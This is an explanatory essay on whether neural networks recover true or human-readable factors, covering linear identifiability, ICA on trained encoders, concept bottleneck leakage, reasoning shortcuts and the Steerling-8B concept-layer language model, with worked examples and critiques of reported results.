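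This test works for linear codes, and only if the repainting changes only colour. If darker paint also made the objects look smaller, the test could reject the correct code. The learner does not always have to know which factor each intervention changed. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) suggests training one model for each possible assignment of interventions to factors and keeping the one that fits the data best.

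### What ordinary training already settles

Most networks learn from labels or, in language models, from the next token. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that this fixes the last hidden layer up to a linear map. In the networks they studied, the final step compares the activation f(x) with a learned vector g(y) for each possible answer y:

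p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summed over all answers y′

Suppose two such networks give every answer the same probability for every input. The proof has three steps:

1. For any two answers A and B, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in both networks. Taking logarithms removes the sums and leaves f₁(x)·(g₁(A) − g₁(B)) = f₂(x)·(g₂(A) − g₂(B)).
2. If the layer has M units, collecting M pairs of answers gives M such equations, or L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x). The columns of L₁ and L₂ are the differences between answer vectors.
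3. If both matrices are invertible, then f₂(x) = A f₁(x), with the same matrix A for every input.

The last step needs at least M + 1 possible answers, where M is the number of units. The smallest GPT-2 language model has 768 units and about 50,000 possible tokens, so it easily meets this requirement, but a classifier with 512 units and ten classes does not.

The network's outputs don't determine the matrix A. If we multiply every activation f(x) by an invertible matrix and every answer vector g(y) by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, all the products f(x)·g(y) stay the same. One network could therefore store colour and size in separate units while another with identical outputs stores them in a rotated or skewed code.

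Some properties stay the same under any such change. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". It proves that, under suitable conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all next-token predictors with the same output probabilities or in none. A linear probe that works on one of these networks has an equivalent on the others. Lengths, right angles and the meanings of single units can change.

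Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. As the theory predicts, the models' last layers were closer to linear maps of one another than their earlier layers were. But the theorem only relates networks to one another, so their representations could match and still have little to do with the true factors.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that, under extra assumptions about the world, a classifier trained in the standard way recovers the true factors up to a linear map. They assumed that the factors of each example form a point on a sphere, that the examples of each class scatter evenly around a centre, and that there are enough well-spread classes. The result would help explain why linear probes work so often, but it is hard to know whether real classes are arranged this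 way.

For language models, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, treated concepts as hidden variables with a limited number of values. If the text almost determines the concepts, and some further conditions hold, then the last layer is approximately

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

The list in brackets has one entry for each combination of concept values, not one for each concept. Two yes-or-no concepts, such as "French" and "past tense", give four entries, and 20 give more than a million. That is far more than the number of units in the layer, so A has to compress the list as well as mix it. Two inputs that differ only in tense will still differ along a tense direction, which a linear probe can find. Liu and colleagues left extracting each concept's probability to future work.

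Tests of the result on 27 yes-or-no concepts in Llama and Pythia models used pairs of texts that differed in one concept. Each concept's direction lined up with the weights of its own linear classifier and much less with the weights of the other concepts' classifiers. But the directions and the classifiers came from the same pairs, so some of this agreement was expected.

### Adding ICA to a finished network

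If training leaves only a linear map undetermined, ICA might be able to remove it. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) tried this on ordinary networks in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. They distinguished statistical identifiability, which is whether repeated training gives the same code, from structural identifiability, which is whether that code matches the true factors.

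Their theorem extends to earlier layers if the rest of the network roughly preserves distances, so that steps of equal size in the code change the output by nearly equal amounts. If the rest of the network stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, two training runs agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). The square root is 0 when L = 0, 0.14 when L = 0.01 and 0.46 when L = 0.1, so even slight distortion weakens the guarantee. ICA can then determine the rotation.

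Matching the true factors also requires that the factors be independent and non-Gaussian, that the autoencoder reconstruct its inputs perfectly, and that the process that makes the pictures roughly preserve distances. Moving a white square sideways meets this last condition, because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. Resizing the square meets it less well, because each step changes more pixels when the square is large.

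Nelson and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder on four disentanglement data sets, varying only its weight decay, and applied ICA to the code. The average score for how far each unit encodes only one factor rose from 0.39 to 0.65, above the β-VAE's score but below the 0.76 of Hsu and colleagues' quantized model. Nelson and colleagues describe their results as state of the art but leave that model out of their comparison. Like Hsu and colleagues, they used labels to choose the best models.

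ICA was less successful at making separate training runs agree. For two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, it closed only 25% of the gap in agreement between pairing up the units and applying the best possible rotation. For image autoencoders, it closed 38% to 59% of the gap.

The most practical test used OpenPhenom, a large autoencoder for microscope images of cells. These images vary with the laboratory plate and equipment as well as the biology. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise cells with a particular edited gene, and tested them on plates not used in training. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random edited example above a random unedited one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows averages over six genes. Its last column shows how much better the most useful quarter of the units predicted the edit than the rest did.

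| Code | AUROC | Advantage of the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.690 | 16% |
| Whitened | 0.717 | 33% |
| Whitened, then rotated at random | 0.703 | 29% |
| Whitened, then rotated by ICA | 0.733 | 39% |

About two-thirds of the total gain came from whitening alone. ICA did better than a random rotation by 0.03, which is the fairest comparison because the two codes hold the same information and differ only in their axes. The classifiers were decision trees, which split the data on one unit at a time and so benefit when a single unit carries useful information. The result is good evidence that ICA found better axes for this task, but nobody checked whether each unit followed one biological factor.

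### Unchecked assumptions and unnamed units

Every guarantee here depends on assumptions about data whose true factors are unknown. Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their distance condition is difficult to test. Researchers have begun to study what happens when an assumption is wrong. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) guarantees that groups of factors can be approximately recovered in some of these cases, but leaves approximate recovery of single factors to future work. Its experiments use synthetic data.

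A model can score well on the usual measures without recovering the true factors. Tests by Joshi and colleagues showed that correlated factors or too few examples can produce a high MCC, which *ICE-BeeM* takes to mean that a model has recovered the true factors. These problems are less likely to affect the iVAE experiment, because its sources were independent and it had 40,000 samples for five units. The other common score, R², measures how much of each factor's variation a reader can predict from the code. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) warns that a high R² is not evidence of identifiability when the factors influence one another, since a reader can still predict one factor from a code that contains only another.

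Even when the units are perfectly identified, the theorems do not determine their order or sign, so a person still has to work out which unit represents size and whether higher values mean larger or smaller.

There may also be more than one correct set of factors. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit with temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A code with units for temperature and current is complete, but a unit that follows voltage is also correct. Which description is better depends on its intended use, so it can't be determined from the code alone.

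## Do labelled concept units mean what their labels say?

When several sets of factors describe the data equally well, as in the electrical circuit, people can choose one set and label it. A concept bottleneck model gives each chosen concept its own unit. Every prediction passes through these units, so a person should be able to see which concepts led to it and correct any that are wrong.

### Two losses, three ways to train

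The idea predates modern deep networks. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it for them, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, have since put a concept layer inside a language model. A first network, g, turns the input x into concept values ĉ, and a second, usually much smaller network, f, turns those values into the prediction ŷ:

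x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = f(ĉ)

The concept loss measures how far the values ĉ are from the concept labels c, and the task loss measures how far the prediction ŷ is from the right answer y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to use them:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the right answers using the true concept values as its input. The two networks first work together after training.
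- Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on the values that g produces, so f can adapt to g's errors.
- Joint training fits both at once to the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. The task loss can then change the concept units too, and the smaller λ is, the more it does so.

They tried all three on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird dataset, called CUB, has since become the standard test for concept bottlenecks.

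| Training | Knee grade, typical error | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy by a few percentage points on the birds, where the concept units matched about 97% of their labels.

To test corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concept values with the values in the data set, simulating an expert who makes no mistakes. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, independent training gave the best results, as expected, since its f had learned from true values. On the birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes.

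Correcting the concepts to their true values slightly raised the error of one model, a joint model for the X-rays with a small λ of 0.01. Its f had come to rely on something in the units other than the concepts.

### How a correct unit can carry too much

Leakage is information that a concept unit carries beyond the concept in its label. Suppose a unit labelled "wing colour" gives the probability that a bird's wings are red. Species A and B both have red wings, but the unit's value is 0.62 for every bird of species A and 0.71 for every bird of species B. A classifier can therefore use the unit to tell the two species apart, even though their wings are the same colour.

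Both values are above 0.5, so the unit correctly reads "red" every time and its concept accuracy is 100%. If f received only the label "red", it could not tell the two species apart and would be right half the time. With the exact values, it can apply the rule "species B if the value is above 0.665" and always be right.

Suppose a person looks at a bird of species A, confirms that its wings are red and sets the value to 1. The rule then gives species B. If the person does this for every bird, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although every correction was accurate.

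The concept loss does little to prevent this. It pushes values towards 1, but 0.98 and 0.99 distinguish the species as well as 0.62 and 0.71 do. The usual loss, −log ĉ, is only 0.020 for 0.98 and 0.010 for 0.99.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) found strong evidence of leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to a single unit. On the knee X-rays, a predictor given the true value of one concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with one unit had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten units. The single unit predicted the grade much better than the true value of its concept did, so it must carry other information about the X-ray. With independent training, one-unit models had errors close to those of the predictors given the true concepts.

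Keeping the task loss away from the concept units does not remove the extra information. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained two units, "is 4" and "is 5", on handwritten digits, then trained a second network to predict from those two values whether a digit was odd or even. They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true concept values were always "no" and should have allowed only guessing, or 50% accuracy. The second network reached 69%. The "is 4" unit's probability depends on how close an image is to the boundary between 4s and other digits, which varies by digit. Independent training prevents f from learning to exploit such differences, but the units still contain them.

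In a second experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the task was to decide whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the bottleneck had labelled units for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two had an AUROC of 0.875 (guessing gives 0.5), the best possible without the third. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, and each of its two units predicted the third quantity at about 0.75.

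### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the comparison between a unit and its true concept into a score. The concepts-task leakage of unit i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here I is the mutual information with the answer y, and H(y) is the entropy of the answer, the total information there is about it. For the two red-winged species, the unit's exact value determines the species and the true wing colour gives no information about it, so the CTL is 1, the maximum. A companion score measures how much more information the units carry about one another than the true concepts do. The comparison with the true concepts is needed because some concepts are related anyway, such as black wings and dark wings.

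Concept and task accuracy can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures from 3D Shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both got every concept and every answer right. When the researchers corrected all the concepts, the first model was as accurate as a predictor trained on true concept values, while the second was 67 percentage points less accurate. Across eight data settings, the correlation between the CTL and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and values above about 10 began to interfere with learning the task.

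### Repairs and what they give up

The simplest fix is to round each unit to 0 or 1 before f receives it. In the wing-colour case, both species become 1 and the leak disappears. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concept labels were uninformative about the answer. Accuracy was still high with unrounded (soft) units but fell to about 50% with rounded (hard) units, as it should. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes lower accuracy as the drawback of rounding.

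Preventing leakage can greatly reduce accuracy. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared hard and soft models on PartImageNet, which has only 40 concepts for 158 object classes. The hard models had almost no leakage as measured by the CTL, but were only 9% to 10% accurate. The soft models reached 71% to 75%, close to the 77% of an ordinary network. A predictor given the true concepts reached about 12%, so nearly all of the soft models' accuracy came from information that the labels did not describe.

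On the birds, in contrast, hard models were as accurate as soft ones, at 72% to 73%. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, give a reason to distrust this comparison. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up the bird labels by majority vote, giving all birds of one species the same labels. A network that recognises the species can then predict all 112 attributes without detecting features of the wings or beak. Saralajew and colleagues went back to the original labels for each photograph. Predictors given the true attributes identified at most 37.5% of the birds, but the rounded units of a joint bottleneck trained on those labels were enough to identify 52%. The labels are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, but the gap suggests that rounded units leak too. The CTL could easily miss this because it examines one unit at a time,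 while eight yes-or-no units together can form 256 patterns, enough to give each of the 200 species its own.

If the concept list is incomplete, another option is to add a side channel, a set of unlabelled units in the bottleneck meant to carry the information the concepts lack. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with the missing third concept, however, an extra unit did not reliably learn that concept, and the labelled units still leaked. Koh and colleagues note that the side channel may also carry information about a labelled concept, in which case correcting the labelled unit leaves the other copy unchanged.

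Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is nevertheless worth having. He trained a model on the birds with only 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units, adding a loss that penalises answers that are still wrong after all the concepts have been corrected. The model identified 73% of the birds, compared with 48% for an independently trained bottleneck, and correcting concepts still improved its accuracy. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted units, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the independent bottleneck.

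These results show that a leaky model can respond sensibly to corrections, but it still isn't fully readable, because the extra 25 points come from unlabelled information. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete set of concepts can't fully explain the answer in a leak-free model either, so the leaky model loses little and predicts much better. The choice therefore depends on whether the user mainly wants an accurate model that accepts corrections or one whose predictions follow from its concepts alone.

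Correcting only some of a model's concepts can make it worse, and people will usually check only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained similar models with 50 bird concepts and Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting all the concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the average loss was at some stage higher than before any correction. Adding another loss that penalises each harmful step reduced this share to 51.4% and made the remaining harm much smaller, with almost no change in accuracy.

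Concept embedding models give each concept more room. The network computes two vectors for concept i, one for "present" (vᵢ⁺) and one for "absent" (vᵢ⁻), along with a probability pᵢ, and f receives the blend

pᵢvᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)vᵢ⁻

A person sees only pᵢ. Setting it to 1 selects the "present" vector, but the network computed that vector from the picture, so it can also contain clues to the species. Corrections leave these clues in place, which helps explain why such models often respond well to corrections. Parisini and colleagues point out that a good response to corrections is therefore not evidence of low leakage in these models.

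Saralajew and colleagues measured how much information the visible probabilities leave out. Trained on labels for each photograph, the embedding model identified 67.5% of the birds. A simple classifier trained on its probabilities identified 52.2%, while one trained on its vectors identified 68.6%. They also trained a version on the species-level labels and blurred the body part that a concept referred to. The concept's probability fell by only 0.034 on average, although the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the CTL was 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, based on one training run of each. A different architecture scored 0.002, but only because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score is reassuring only if the model uses its concept units.

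Concept whitening whitens a layer, as ICA does, but then chooses the rotation that makes examples of each named concept score highest on that concept's axis. It can leave other axes free for unnamed information. Its weakness is that whitened units are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. For example, a number distributed symmetrically around zero is uncorrelated with its square but determines it completely. Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a model on digits and found that its axes passed the method's tests of purity. Yet the researchers could still predict "is 1", "is 2" and "is 3" from any of the axes they examined, partly because each axis summarised a larger set of numbers that the rest of the network could use.

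An ordinary concept loss trains a unit to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, target this cause more directly by adding a penalty on any information beyond the concept. In the tests by Alshami and colleagues, the resulting model identified 74% of the birds, slightly more than the other models, but its concept accuracy was only 72%, compared with 95% to 96% for the others.

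### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A unit without leakage can still be wrong. This happens most easily when researchers train a network with the correct answers and a rule for computing them from the concepts, but without concept labels. The network may then learn unintended concept values that satisfy the rule, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

Suppose a network sees pictures of two handwritten digits. It reads each picture as a number from 0 to 9, a fixed rule adds the two readings, and training rewards a correct sum. In every training pair, one digit is even and the other is odd. Reading each digit correctly gives perfect accuracy, but so does the following scheme:

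- read every even digit as one higher (0 as 1, 2 as 3, and so on up to 8 as 9);
- read every odd digit as one lower (1 as 0, 3 as 2, and so on up to 9 as 8).

The pair 4 and 7 becomes 5 and 6, which still add up to 11. Every training sum is right even though all ten digits are wrong.

If the network reads every picture of a given digit in the same way, this is the only wrong scheme that fits. Let r(d) be the reading of digit d. Every even digit e and odd digit o must satisfy r(e) + r(o) = e + o, so r(e) − e = o − r(o). This holds for every such pair, so both sides must equal the same constant, k. The readings must be between 0 and 9, which leaves only k = 0, the correct scheme, and k = 1, the shortcut.

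A single digit label rules out the shortcut. If the network has to read a 4 as 4, then k = 0 and the sums determine all the other digits. A training pair with two even digits also rules it out, without any digit label. For 2 and 4, the shortcut gives 3 + 5 = 8 instead of 6. In practice, a large network could memorise one labelled picture as an exception, so labelling several would be safer.

We can use the same reasoning to find where labels are necessary for other collections of pairs. We draw a line between any two digits that occur together in training. If a connected group of digits can be divided into two sets, with lines only between the sets, then adding a constant to the readings in one set and subtracting it from those in the other leaves every sum unchanged. Labelling one digit in such a group is enough to determine the readings for the rest. If a group can't be divided this way,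 for instance because 0, 1 and 2 all occur with one another, the sums alone determine every reading in it.

### Agreement with the reader

The digit shortcut supports the argument by Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, that a representation has to match the reader's concepts as well as being disentangled, because a person who reads a unit labelled "size" assumes that it means what they mean by size. They say each unit should depend on only one of the reader's concepts, and rise or fall steadily as that concept increases.

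The shortcut scores very well on the usual measures. Its DCI disentanglement is 1, because each unit follows one of the two pictures and ignores the other, and anyone who knows the scheme can recover every digit. Its CTL is 0, because a shuffled digit contains as much information about the sum as the true one. Even its MCC is 0.94 for pictures chosen at random, because no reading is off by more than one. Yet a person who trusts the labels will misread every digit. The shortcut does fail the requirement of steady change, because the reading falls from 1 to 0 when the true digit rises from 0 to 1.

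But a reading can change steadily with the true digit and still be wrong. Suppose separate networks read the left and right pictures, the left digit is always between 0 and 8, and the right digit is always between 1 and 9. The left network can read every digit one too high and the right network every digit one too low. Both readings then rise steadily with the true digits, the MCC is a perfect 1, and every sum is right, but every individual reading is wrong. A correct reading also requires the network's scale to match the reader's, which again takes at least one label.

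With real pictures, training on concept labels can make a unit respond to something other than what its name suggests. Saralajew and colleagues built a bird model in which each concept score came from one small patch of the photograph, so they could check where the evidence was. When they trained it on species-level labels, the scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80% of the time, but the scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time. The model mostly used the head to predict body, wing and tail concepts, because the head is a good guide to the species and the species determines all the labels. (Probes can exploit correlated labels in the same way.) Training on labels for each photograph changed the figures to 59% for the head and 46% for the body, though the scores for tail and leg concepts still peaked in the right place less than 10% of the time.

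Alshami and colleagues tested whether units would still follow their concepts when attributes appeared in unusual combinations. They used synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute had replaced another. Six kinds of concept bottleneck detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance, although five of the six had concept accuracies of at least 95% on ordinary photographs. This test gives much stronger evidence than maps of the pixels a unit seems to depend on. In the same study, the share of such a map that fell on the correct part of the bird varied from 22% to 68%, depending on the model and the mapping method.

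Some newer models avoid the cost of human labels by taking their concepts from other networks. One method asks a language model for a list of concepts, then uses CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, to score how well each concept fits each picture. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that these labels are only as reliable as CLIP, whose scores may not reflect what is in a particular picture.

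Human labels for the same concept can also disagree. Saralajew and colleagues found that species-level labels and the original annotations of each photograph agreed for only 82% of picture-concept pairs. The species-level label "red wings" means that the species typically has red wings, even if they are out of sight in the photograph, while the original annotation means that an annotator marked red wings in that photograph. A unit that matches one kind of label perfectly will often be wrong by the other, and readers can't tell from its name which kind it matches.

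## Can a language model be built with readable units?

A bottleneck model for birds can work with a list of 112 attributes. A language model has to write about almost anything, so it needs a much longer list of concepts and a huge amount of text labelled with them. Madsen and colleagues used other networks to write the list and label the text. They then trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Just before choosing a word, the model rewrites its final hidden state in terms of 33,732 named concepts and some other parts.

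The researchers work for Guide Labs, which markets the model through a product called Clarity, so they have a commercial interest in the results. Most of the evidence about the model comes from them. The company released the base model's weights in February 2026, so others can check the results.

### Making the list and labelling the text

The labelling took three steps:

1. The team cut 6.6 million documents (web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers) into 44 million chunks, most of them about 150 tokens long. Mistral-Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, tagged each chunk with short phrases for its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
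2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups, had Mistral-Small name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Short lists of tones, demographic references and safety-related topics brought the total to 33,732 concepts.
3. A much smaller network learned to assign these concepts from 2.3 million of the chunks. It then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

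The labels became less accurate at each step. Mistral-Small also rated how clearly each chunk showed its labels, on a scale up to 5 where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present". The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts 3.50, and the small network's labels on new text 2.94. Steerling therefore learned from many labels that fit their text only loosely.

In a separate study, people checked the names. For each of 100 concepts, they saw only the words that were unusually common in its chunks of text. They recognised a concept in 55% of cases and found the list incoherent in 17%. Other annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the word lists without knowing where the names came from. Mistral-Small's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts averaged at most 2.72. This is good evidence that the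 names suit the texts grouped under them, but the study did not involve Steerling's own units.

### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling is a diffusion language model. Training hides some of the tokens in a text and teaches the model to fill them in, and the finished model writes in blocks of 64 tokens. At each position, 32 transformer layers produce a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes h straight to its output layer. Steerling first rewrites it as a sum:

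h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The named part, k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ, is the sum of the named concepts' directions Kᵢ, each multiplied by a value kᵢ between 0 and 1. The unnamed part û has the same form, but its 101,196 concepts have no labels, and training determines what they represent. The remainder ε is h − k̂ − û. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each position.

The output layer gives every possible token y a score, called a logit, by multiplying h̄ with a learned vector W_y. Because this step is linear, the logit splits exactly into one term per concept, plus one for the remainder:

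logit of y = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

In an example with invented numbers, the hidden state has only two units, h = (2.5, 1.0). The named concept "law" has the direction (2, 0) and the value 0.9, so it contributes (1.8, 0). "Sport" has the direction (0, 2) and the value 0.1, so it contributes (0, 0.2). A single unnamed concept contributes (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a remainder of (0.2, 0.3). The output vectors are (2, 1) for "judge" and (0, 2) for "goal".

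| Part | "judge" | "goal" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 3.6 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Sport | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Unnamed concept | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Remainder | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Logit | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

A difference of 4.0 makes "judge" e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as "goal". If we set "law" to 0 and keep the other parts the same, the difference falls to 0.4 and "judge" is only 1.5 times as likely. We can calculate this change exactly from the table, without running the model again.

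### Four losses and the true labels

The formula would hold even if the concept values were meaningless, so training has to give them their meaning. It combines four losses:

- The language-modelling loss rewards correct guesses for the hidden tokens.
- The concept loss compares the values of the named concepts with the labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed part to match whatever the correctly labelled concepts leave out of h.
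- The independence loss penalises covariance between the named part and the unnamed part, to stop them from storing the same information.

A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't show which words express the concept. The concept loss therefore combines the concept's values k₁, k₂, … at the chunk's hidden tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once, 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)⋯. Values of 0.1 at 20 tokens satisfy a label as well as a value of 0.88 at one token, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88, so a unit can score well by being slightly active everywhere.

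Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 is hard to interpret because chunks typically have only about eight labels out of 33,732. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) also reports an AUROC of 0.962 for detecting the named concepts in new text, which is a more useful measure.

To limit leakage, training often replaces the named part with one computed from the true labels, as in the independent training of Koh and colleagues. The finished model has no labels to rely on, so the probability of replacement falls from one to one half during the first half of pretraining, and to zero in a final stage of 150 billion tokens called mid-training.

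Continued use of the true labels in training made the concepts match their names much better. Mistral-Small rated, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most matched the concept's name. In a test with a smaller model, this alignment score reached about 3.7 when training kept using the true labels half the time. It stayed near 2.6 when their use fell to zero early on, although the model predicted text equally well. None of the team's scores measures leakage itself, which could occur in mid-training, when the model comes to depend entirely on its own concept values.

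### How much do the named concepts carry?

The team's concept contribution score is meant to show that predictions depend on concepts and not on the remainder. For each prediction it takes the absolute size of the three parts of the logit:

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

Steerling scores 0.876. But this counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, and the reconstruction loss trains the unnamed part to absorb everything that the labels do not explain. Suppose the "law" unit in the invented example had a value of only 0.1, and the unnamed concept made up the difference:

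| | "Law" at 0.9 | "Law" at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Unnamed concept | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Remainder | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Logit of "judge" | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Concept contribution | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Share of named concepts alone | 0.63 | 0.10 |

Both versions make the same prediction and have the same score, but a person could read most of the prediction from the named concepts in one version and almost none of it in the other.

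Madsen and colleagues report only the combined score, so the share from the named concepts alone could be anywhere between 0 and 0.876. One of their tests suggests that the unnamed part matters a good deal. When they compressed the directions of the unnamed concepts in a smaller model to save memory and left the named ones unchanged, the score fell from about 0.90 to 0.80. Anyone with the released weights could measure the named share directly, which would be more informative than the published score.

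Taking absolute values is also a problem because parts that cancel still count in full. If the named concepts added 5 to a logit, the unnamed ones subtracted 5 and the remainder added 1, the contribution score would be 10/11, or 0.91, although the whole net logit came from the remainder.

The unnamed concepts can still be readable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes naming them after training by looking at the tokens they promote. One concept covers British spellings, another the word for "you" in six languages, and another broken Unicode characters. On a coherence score computed from the model's own representations, most unnamed concepts scored about 0.20 to 0.30 and most named ones 0.35 to 0.45. But because the labels did not define the unnamed concepts in advance, the names given to them later are interpretations that someone still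 has to check, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

### Does disentanglement improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues claim that models like Steerling become more disentangled as they grow. They trained models with the concept layer, ranging from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters, and measured concept loss, independence loss, concept contribution and alignment. All four improved with more training compute, both in diffusion models and in ordinary models that predict the next token.

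"Disentangled" has a narrow meaning here, because the independence loss only compares the whole named part with the whole unnamed part. It doesn't test whether single units are polysemantic, for example whether the unit for "law" also responds to politics. The models are also trained to reduce this loss, among others, so a lower loss in larger models is evidence that they get better at their training task, which is much less surprising than a separation they weren't trained to produce.

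The loss also doesn't adjust for the size of the values. It adds up squared covariances, not correlations, so halving every value in the named part would divide the loss by four without reducing any correlation. This could explain some of the difference between small and large models.

The team used the smaller models to predict the 8-billion-parameter model's scores in two ways. One prediction used only the total computation. The other used the number of parameters and the number of training tokens separately, and it fitted the smaller models better.

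| Score | Better when | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment (1 to 5) | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the independence loss was better than the prediction from computation. But it was about 2.5 times as high as the prediction from the better-fitting formula.

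The training schedule seems to matter at least as much as model size. In the scaling experiment, independence losses were between 30 and 80 before the last phase of training and between 5 and 20 after it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the loss stayed low for most of pretraining and then rose sharply. The team attributes the rise to hiding too many tokens and using true labels less often. The loss was 1.91 at the end of pretraining, fell to 1.55 after mid-training, and rose to 2.86 after the model had learned to follow instructions, so by this measure the final model was less disentangled than it had been at the end of pretraining.

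The alignment score is better evidence because none of the losses in the scaling experiment trained for it. Concept directions still came to promote fitting words, and this improved mainly with more training text. Steerling's score of 3.77 is a little below 4, which means the promoted words mostly fit the concept, with some noise. In the 8-billion-parameter run, the score had peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining, so more text did not keep improving it. Mistral-Small, which had tagged the text and named the concepts, also judged the words here. The score measures only whether the words a concept promotes fit it, not whether the concept's unit is active at the right times.

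### What readability costs

To measure the penalty for adding the concept layer, Madsen and colleagues compared the models in the scaling experiment with versions that lacked the layer. They conclude that the penalty is small and stays fixed as models grow. An earlier post, Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, calls this a "fixed tax".

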